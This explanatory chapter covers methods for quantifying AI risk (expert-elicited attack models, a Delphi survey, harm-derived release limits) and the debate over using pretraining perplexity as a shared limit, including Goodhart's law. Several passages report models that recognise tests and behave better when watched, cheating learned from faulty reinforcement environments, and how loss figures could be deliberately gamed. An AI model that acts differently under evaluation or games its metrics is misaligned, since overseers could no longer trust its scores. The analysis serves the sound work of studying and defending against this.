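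The second step is to break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. Narrow stages are easier to estimate than a whole scenario. But if each expert imagines the attack unfolding differently, the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen.

Next, they use mostly past incidents to estimate all these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, so they can later isolate what AI adds. As a check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The reviewer was evidently paying attention, but one person's objections to false figures are weak evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

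For the fourth step, they need indicators of what an AI model can do, and they mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as sources of risk and scores as inputs to a risk model, so a benchmark score is not itself an estimate of risk.

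In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the scenario. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to produce a certain kind of malware if a given task is the hardest that its AI model can reliably do. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss the answers and revise their own. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues are also trying out language models as simulated experts. The simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, though this comparison doesn't test how accurate the human estimates are.

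The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, the probabilities multiply. If either of two independent routes is enough, such as a deceptive email that gets attackers in 30% of the time and a software flaw that does so 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

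Since every input is uncertain, a computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one of the experts, draws a value for each input from the range that expert gave, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution. An analyst can use it to find, for example, the probability that a year's losses will exceed $1 billion.

### Welfare fraud with and without AI

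Suppose criminal groups submit false welfare applications to Irene Dacosta's city under invented names. To collect any money, a group needs forged documents that pass inspection, someone who can get through a telephone interview, and enough time to withdraw the payment before the city notices. Analysts estimate the following:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
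| False applications per group in a year | 50 | 100 |
| Documents pass inspection | 30% | 50% |
| Applicant passes the interview | 20% | 40% |
| Group withdraws the money in time | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per successful application | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected annual loss | €300,000 | €3,000,000 |

Without AI, 1,000 applications with a 3% chance of success produce 30 successful frauds. With AI, 3,000 applications with a 10% chance produce 300. The expected loss rises by €2.7 million.

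The experts disagree about the interview. One thinks that an AI-generated voice would fool interviewers 10% of the time, and another thinks 80%. The expected loss changes in proportion:

| Chance of passing the interview with AI | Expected annual loss | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €750,000 | €450,000 |
| 40% | €3,000,000 | €2,700,000 |
| 80% | €6,000,000 | €5,700,000 |

The estimated loss varies eightfold depending on one disputed probability, but the city may not need to settle the dispute completely. Suppose it could halve the loss by checking identities in person, at a cost of €1 million a year. The checks would pay for themselves if the loss were above €2 million, which corresponds to a chance of passing the interview above 27%. Experts who put that chance at 40% and 80% would therefore agree that the checks are worth paying for. To find out whether the expert who says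 10% is right, the city could make 200 test calls with artificial voices, which would measure a rate of 40% to within about 7 percentage points. The calculation omits the effect on honest applicants who can't easily travel to an office, so the city would have to consider them separately.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the 90% range for each of the six runs from half the best guess to double it. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and nine in ten simulated results fall between roughly €0.5 million and €16 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, that range widens to about €50,000 to €190 million.

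Some of the inputs would probably be correlated, since more groups will try this fraud if artificial voices work well. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers it attracts.

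They also say their method probably underestimates risks dominated by a few enormous losses, because their experts give a range for the average outcome and not for the worst ones. They don't claim it works for bias or effects on employment, where there may be no attacker and no clear sequence of steps.

### What 272 experts expect

Another approach is to ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

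The study divided AI risk into 24 areas, and participants rated only those they knew about, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. For each area, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Participants did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that both would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

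With no new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. Five areas ranked highest for average severity:

| Area | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
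| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

With pragmatic safeguards, five areas stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 areas stayed at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The intervals show how much an average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far it is from the truth. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and those who specialise in one danger may be especially worried about it. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap between these figures and the survey averages comes from a stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one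 tournament meant 800 million deaths.

The definition in the Delphi study is also very broad. At $9 million per death, the figure US agencies have used, a million deaths would equal $9 trillion, or 90 times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. The experts may have interpreted that threshold differently from one another. Cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, according to an estimate used by Anterola and colleagues. If AI raised that by 4% for five years, the extra losses would reach $100 billion. An expert who added up losses this way could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who pictured a single attack.

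A reader also cannot combine the estimates for the 18 areas into one figure. If each area had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they think catastrophes in different areas are likely to be correlated.

The study is therefore better evidence of what worries these experts than of how likely a catastrophe is. It is also only a rough ranking, because the intervals for most of the top five areas overlap.

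### Limits derived from expected harm

If someone can estimate the harm a model would cause, they can work backwards from an acceptable level of harm to a limit on the model's release. Anterola and colleagues try this because AI companies define dangerous capabilities in different words, which makes their safety policies hard to compare. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate:

expected annual harm = attacks per year × probability of success × damage per success

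They start from the estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses, treat it as the harm without AI, and divide it among ten types of attack. They then ask what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For ransomware attacks that take over a large company's network, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

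They use $1 billion, a figure from a California law on advanced AI, as the benchmark for acceptable harm. This is 1.5% of $67.9 billion. To stay within the benchmark, a company would therefore have to use identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards to reduce attackers' effective access to 1.5% of what public release would give them.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind this figure are weak. They chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. Their figure is a year's total from many incidents, whereas the California figure applies to a single incident. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. Their firmest conclusion is that public release would exceed the $1 billion benchmark. This holds across the whole 90% range for existing cybercrime losses, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but that range doesn't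 cover errors in their other assumptions.

The cyber limit they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and they argue that this change is reason enough to act.

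Anterola and colleagues apply the limit only when the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero, so that it doesn't depend on one fluke. But their bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so a fluke would still trigger the limit. That may be tolerable if the result is only extra safeguards. Failing to apply the limit when it is needed is more worrying. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Yet they list Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten, as having a success rate below 5%.

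For biological weapons, they use the same equation but give no number, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. They conclude that experts would first have to estimate how much AI helps at the stages where physical obstacles and a lack of practical skill now stop most attackers.

AI that speeds up AI research could worsen many different harms and has no precedent, so for this risk they instead look for a limit that the leading companies' own policies already imply. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to double the usual rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress, because OpenAI's figure adds four months of progress in each of three months and Anthropic's adds one in each of twelve. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough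 to fit either.

Their proposed limit is therefore progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved at 2.7 times the trend by the time of Mythos Preview, so they did not cross the limit. The limit is easy to check, but it reflects what companies have already accepted, and nobody has shown that progress at four times the trend would be safe.

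### False precision

A figure like $67.9 billion looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare unlike risks or divide a budget. It adds that some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history to base an estimate on.

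Anterola and colleagues, for example, estimated the chance of completing a network takeover in two ways. The simulated attacks gave 60%, but multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages gave 8.4%. They report the conflict and use the 60%. Using 8.4% would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The change is fairly small because most of the total comes from simpler attacks, but the researchers chose the inputs for those as well.

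Nuclear engineers had the same argument in the 1970s. The summary of WASH-1400 compared the risk from 100 reactors with everyday dangers and with the risk of being killed by a meteorite, which made nuclear power look extremely safe. Critics doubted that anyone could know the risk was that low, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

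In 1978 the group reported that fault trees and event trees, given adequate data, were the best available tool for estimating the probability of accidents, and it recommended using them more widely. It could not tell whether the study's estimated probability of a core melting was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

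Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so it was right about the kind of accident, even though its overall figure was unreliable. US regulators kept the method and later used its results as one input to their decisions.

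Shared causes are one reason such a figure can be badly wrong. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail once in every million times they are needed. If 5% of failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they will fail together about once in every 20,000 times, or 50 times as often.

AI risks are harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear method assumes analysts can list most ways a system might fail, whereas AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail without any obvious sign of error. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimated probabilities with strict requirements to rule out certain events. Such requirements are difficult to apply to AI because developers train a model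 on data and can't fully explain how it reaches its outputs.

Defenders of quantification reply that an explicit estimate can be criticised and corrected. The Lewis group could find faults in WASH-1400 because its analysts had written down their reasoning and numbers. Murray and colleagues argue that it is hard to disprove a claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase and none appears, the modellers have to re-examine it. In the welfare example, the analysts predicted 300 successful frauds. If thorough audits find only 60, the city can check whether there were fewer applications than expected or more of them failed the interview.

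This is a good argument for estimating frequent harms, but it works less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose that by the end of 2030 no catastrophe has happened in any of the Delphi study's 18 areas. If each area had a 10% chance of one, the probability of five years without any would have been 15% if the areas were independent and 90% if catastrophes always happened together. Their absence would therefore be very weak evidence against the experts' estimates.

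The steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to check. Murray and colleagues intend to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. One of their models predicts that ransomware groups will attack much more often once AI models master a particular benchmark, and they expect security firms to be able to see the increase. But attackers' methods and AI models are changing quickly, so even a clear increase might have another cause.

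## What happens when a metric becomes a limit

Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a company network. A developer subject to that rule would have a reason to want its model to fail, which might make the test a worse guide to what the model can do.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade, and added that using them for control also distorts the activity they measure. If Irene Dacosta's city paid its investigators a bonus for every confirmed fraud,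 we would expect from Goodhart's law that they would record some honest mistakes as fraud. Campbell's law suggests that they would probably also investigate differently, for example by pressing frightened applicants to confess.

### Four kinds of failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Only the adversarial one requires somebody to exploit the metric on purpose.

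A *regressional* failure comes from selecting on a noisy measurement. Suppose ten suppliers each offer the city a chatbot that gives toxic replies 1% of the time, and the city will buy a chatbot only if it scores 0.6% or less in a test of 1,000 replies. At least one has about a 75% chance of passing by luck. If the city buys it, the toxicity rate will then seem to rise to 1%, although nobody cheated and the chatbot hasn't changed.

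An *extremal* failure happens when a metric tracks the harm over the usual range but not beyond it. Among ordinary chatbots, those with fewer toxic replies probably treat applicants better. But if the city requires a rate of exactly zero, the chatbot most likely to meet that limit is one that declines to answer most questions.

In a *causal* failure, someone changes the metric without affecting the harm. Mistreatment by a chatbot leads people to complain, so the number of complaints is a rough guide to how often it happens. If the city replaces its complaints line with a twelve-page form, people will complain less, but the chatbot will mistreat them just as often.

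*Adversarial* failures come from people who know the metric and have their own aims. A developer whose sales depend on a low cheating rate could train its model on the test scenarios. The model might then stop cheating in those scenarios but keep cheating everywhere else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026 two leading AI companies argued publicly about whether to turn a metric into a limit. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

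Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

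loss = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, so the loss is 4.16 / 3, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. If better training raised all three probabilities to 1/2, the loss would fall to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, people also call it log-perplexity.

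On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

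Pachocki argues that most AI engineering, varied as it looks, is a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, perplexity measures the source of progress fairly directly. Perplexity has also remained informative for longer than many benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

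The best argument for a perplexity limit is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the next danger. Companies' own capability thresholds, mostly written in prose, name particular dangers in advance. Pachocki admits that he does not know what abilities will appear below 0.70 and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking models to get worse as perplexity falls. He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

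On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Each numerical limit would determine when a developer has to make its case, and people would judge whether the case was good enough. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

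### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (not the Kaplan who helped define risk as triplets), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

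| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models differ by only about 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

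Outsiders can't check scores on an internal index, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph. The graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out much greater ability. This is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because the public needs assurance that permitted models are not too capable.

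Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. They normally want a model to look as good as possible, but under a limit on loss they would want it to look worse. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he argues that changes to training could raise the loss at almost no cost without weakening the model.

Suppose a rare symbol makes up 1% of the tokens in the test data, and a developer trains its model to give that symbol a probability 22,000 times lower than it otherwise would. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so each appearance of the symbol adds about 10 to the total loss, and the average rises by about 0.1. A loss of 0.76 would become 0.86, although the model would predict everything else about as well as before.

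Two companies' figures can also differ when neither is cheating. On the day Pachocki's proposal appeared, David Manheim, who had helped classify how metrics fail, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models both have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. The second would seem much closer to a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and several OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy. The companies would also need to use the same test data, but for now each uses its own, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of their curves.

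The third objection is that developers who could not lower the loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and, as 凤凰网科技 reports, has evidence that faulty ones, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore increase the harm it was meant to prevent, even if developers obeyed it.

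### How much a cap would miss

Kaplan's comparisons show that models can improve at a fixed loss. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast this happens among models that anyone can download. The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each model's perplexity in a way that does not depend on how it splits text, then fitted an equation of this form:

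capability score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c* measures how much later models improve on earlier ones with the same perplexity. It is 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

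Ivanov is unsure whether the trend would transfer, especially once a cap left methods other than pretraining as the only way to improve. The developers in the sample were free to work on pretraining. Under a cap they would presumably move staff and computing power elsewhere, so the true figure could be well above 52%. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in under a year. If Anthropic's internal index uses roughly the same scale as Ivanov's, that 22-point gain at a fixed loss equals more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate. Ivanov also leaves aside whether developers could raise their perplexity artificially.

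Even so, halving the speed of progress would be a large effect, and Ivanov notes that it might be the right amount. Based on this estimate, a cap on perplexity seems likely to slow progress without stopping it, provided that developers measure honestly.

### When a model recognises the test

A score can also mislead if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, because the score then won't predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it may be in a test *evaluation awareness*. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

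How much this matters depends on how differently the model acts when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of ordinary use, assessors will measure a rate of 1.4%, while the rate in ordinary use will be nearly 10%.

A model may mention the possibility of a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show that suspicion changes behaviour. Assessors can't easily find out by comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs, because the model would be unsuspicious in only about 40 of 1,000 test cases. If it behaved perfectly in all 40, the rule of three would still allow a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7% in such cases.

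Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in testing when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it.

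OpenAI made a comparable discovery when it let staff use a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited use revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

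Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than a test of behaviour. An assessor calculates it from the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to pursue tasks. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on a known dataset.

### Making a limit harder to game

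According to Faisal, Kaplan wants developers to track several measures instead: a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these than to raise one loss figure. For example, a rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3.

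A developer knows a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, but can't measure its final abilities until the model is finished. By then, staff may already be using it to develop the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced models for AI research, which would leave some time for tests. Additional measures also help only if they fail in different ways, so five coding benchmarks that all reward the same shortcut are little better than one.

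Held-out test data, which the developer keeps out of training, prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the answers. Under a limit on loss, the bigger worry is that a developer will deliberately make its model score badly, so an outside assessor should choose the test text after training has finished. Ivanov found that the main result changed little whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or miscellaneous text, although individual datasets agreed less closely. An assessor could therefore choose a new mixture of text for each model. Checking the loss on each token would also reveal the crude trick with the rare symbol.

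Outside evaluators can do these checks only if companies give them access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence is not public, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it, though METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on it. Kaplan suggests going further and placing independent auditors inside the companies, where they could measure models that outsiders can't use.

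Replacing tests regularly makes them harder to train for and avoids the ceiling that models reached on MMLU. But a limit set for an old test can't be applied directly to a new one. If models that score 60% on the old test score anywhere from 35% to 50% on the new one, someone has to decide which figure in that range replaces the old limit. Running both tests on the same models for a while narrows the range, but a company close to the limit will still argue for 50%.

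### The case for simple limits

All these remedies add judgement, because someone has to choose the measures, select the text, appoint the auditors and convert the old limit into a new one. Defenders of simple limits reply that people can game judgement too. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The regulator's experts were using judgement, not a metric, to decide how much training airline pilots needed. They could judge only what Boeing told them, and because of the deception the regulator's report left the software out.

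An AI company under pressure from competitors can usually find reasons why its newest model is an exception, and it may sincerely believe them. If it publicly agreed to a numerical limit a year earlier, it can make that exception only by breaking its promise or tampering with a measurement. An auditor is more likely to be able to prove either of these than to prove that an argument was made in bad faith. With a simple number, every company also knows in advance what its rivals will have to do. Altman and Brockman's proposal loses some of this advantage because somebody must decide whether safeguards are "adequate".

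Simple limits can become outdated, though. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, would rather cap computing power than perplexity. But Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" under California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Better training methods had made the models more capable without taking them past that threshold. Perplexity does reflect gains in pretraining efficiency, which is one reason to prefer it to a count of operations.

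Kaplan's own evidence supports using a limit on loss only to identify models that need strong safeguards. If a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability, a model below 0.70 is very likely capable enough to need them, whatever its developer argues. Some models might be delayed unnecessarily, as GPT-4.5 would have been under a limit of 0.89, but this is a modest drawback if the delay lasts only until the developer has shown that its safeguards work. A loss above 0.70 would not clear a model for release, since o3 would have passed the same 0.89 limit that stopped GPT-4.5.

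## Qualitative review and the reliability of expert judgement

When a model reaches a limit, its developer has to convince someone that the safeguards work, and that person will usually need evidence that metrics don't provide. Reviewers gather this evidence by interviewing people, reading case files, trying to break the system, imagining how it could go wrong and examining its effects on people's rights. These methods all depend on judgement, and psychologists have been comparing expert judgement with formulas for more than eighty years.

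### Interviews and case files

Irene Dacosta's interview revealed that she didn't claim the heating supplement, a harm the city had no column for in its data. But a city that interviews only people who complain will hear mostly from the angriest and most confident. A careful researcher decides beforehand whom to approach, including applicants with short holds, applicants with long holds and people who have stopped claiming.

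The number of interviews affects which harms they are likely to reveal. If a harm affects one applicant in ten, 30 interviews with randomly chosen applicants have a 96% chance of including someone who suffered it. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 26%. A few dozen interviews are therefore likely to reveal common harms but can easily miss rare ones, even severe ones.

Researchers write coding rules to turn transcripts into findings. For example, they might record a "deterred claim" only if the person knew about a benefit, believed they qualified and says they didn't apply because they feared an investigation. Two readers apply the rules separately, then rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. Researchers should also look for contrary cases. If they suspect that the accusing letter frightens people away, they can look for applicants who received it and claimed again.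 If a caseworker had phoned those people first to explain the letter, the problem may be unexplained letters rather than investigations. An outsider can check the researchers' reasoning if they link each finding to the passages behind it and list the explanations they rejected.

In a case review, reviewers use the file to reconstruct what happened. The dashboard records Irene's hold as 49 days, but the file might show that an investigator spent 30 of those days waiting for a tax record that could not have settled anything. Reviewers also need to read files on cases that went well. If investigators were short of time in eight of ten harmful cases and in eight of ten harmless ones, lack of time probably doesn't explain the harm.

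Knowing the outcome can distort a review. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases, after changing some of the outcomes. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points, although the care was identical. Reviewers of an AI incident could avoid this bias by judging the operators' decisions before learning what happened next.

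### Looking for failures in advance

Before launch there are no case files to review, so developers often ask experts to attack the system, which they call red-teaming. Experts can follow up on weaknesses they discover, while a fixed test only repeats questions somebody has already thought of. For example, a fraud investigator testing the city's chatbot might notice that it reveals slightly more to someone who claims to be asking on behalf of a dead relative, and then investigate further. The testers should log every attempt, including the failures, and a second tester should reproduce each success. They should also record their hours, skills and level of access, because finding nothing is weak evidence if two experts had only one afternoon.

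Scenario analysis relies more on imagination. Assessors describe what could happen to particular people and work out the consequences. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) opens with a failure of foresight in 2020, when the UK government used an algorithm to set grades for exams cancelled because of the pandemic and 40% of students got lower grades than expected. The tool it presents draws up a table with a row for each group of people a system might affect and a column for each kind of error. It then writes a short story for each cell, such as one that puts the reader in the place of a job applicant the system has wrongly rejected.

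Ninety-eight crowdworkers and the language model GPT-3 completed stories about five uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis. They produced 4,113 possible harms, and their combined list was more varied than either group's alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that the tool replaces the work of imagining harms with reading a very long list, and they disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a later check. Using it later seems safer, since a team that reads the list first may not think much beyond it.

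A list of harm scenarios doesn't show how likely each harm is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that extra detail can make a story seem more probable, even though every added condition makes it less so. Assessors can limit this problem by writing down what each scenario assumes. They can later compare their scenarios with the incidents that occur, which also shows what they failed to imagine.

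### Fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to a regulator.

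A metric can show that the median payment hold lasts 31 days. A rights assessment examines whether the law allows the city to stop payments before it has found anything, whether it needs to, and whether the gain justifies what applicants lose. Assessors might conclude that accusing someone without giving reasons is unlawful even if the city does it only once, which a metric could not establish. So that others can check the conclusion, the assessors have to name the right, apply the legal test step by step, and record who objected and how the city answered. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam raised this kind of objection, and the city went ahead despite it.

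The official forms don't always lead to such an analysis. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) describes a Dutch questionnaire, IAMA, which asks why an organisation needs AI, what system it will use and how. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero criticises the questionnaire for focusing on the user's needs and the product's features without properly assessing which rights the system might affect. He wants assessors to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm to each right and to revise the estimates as circumstances change, which he thinks is more than Article 27 requires.

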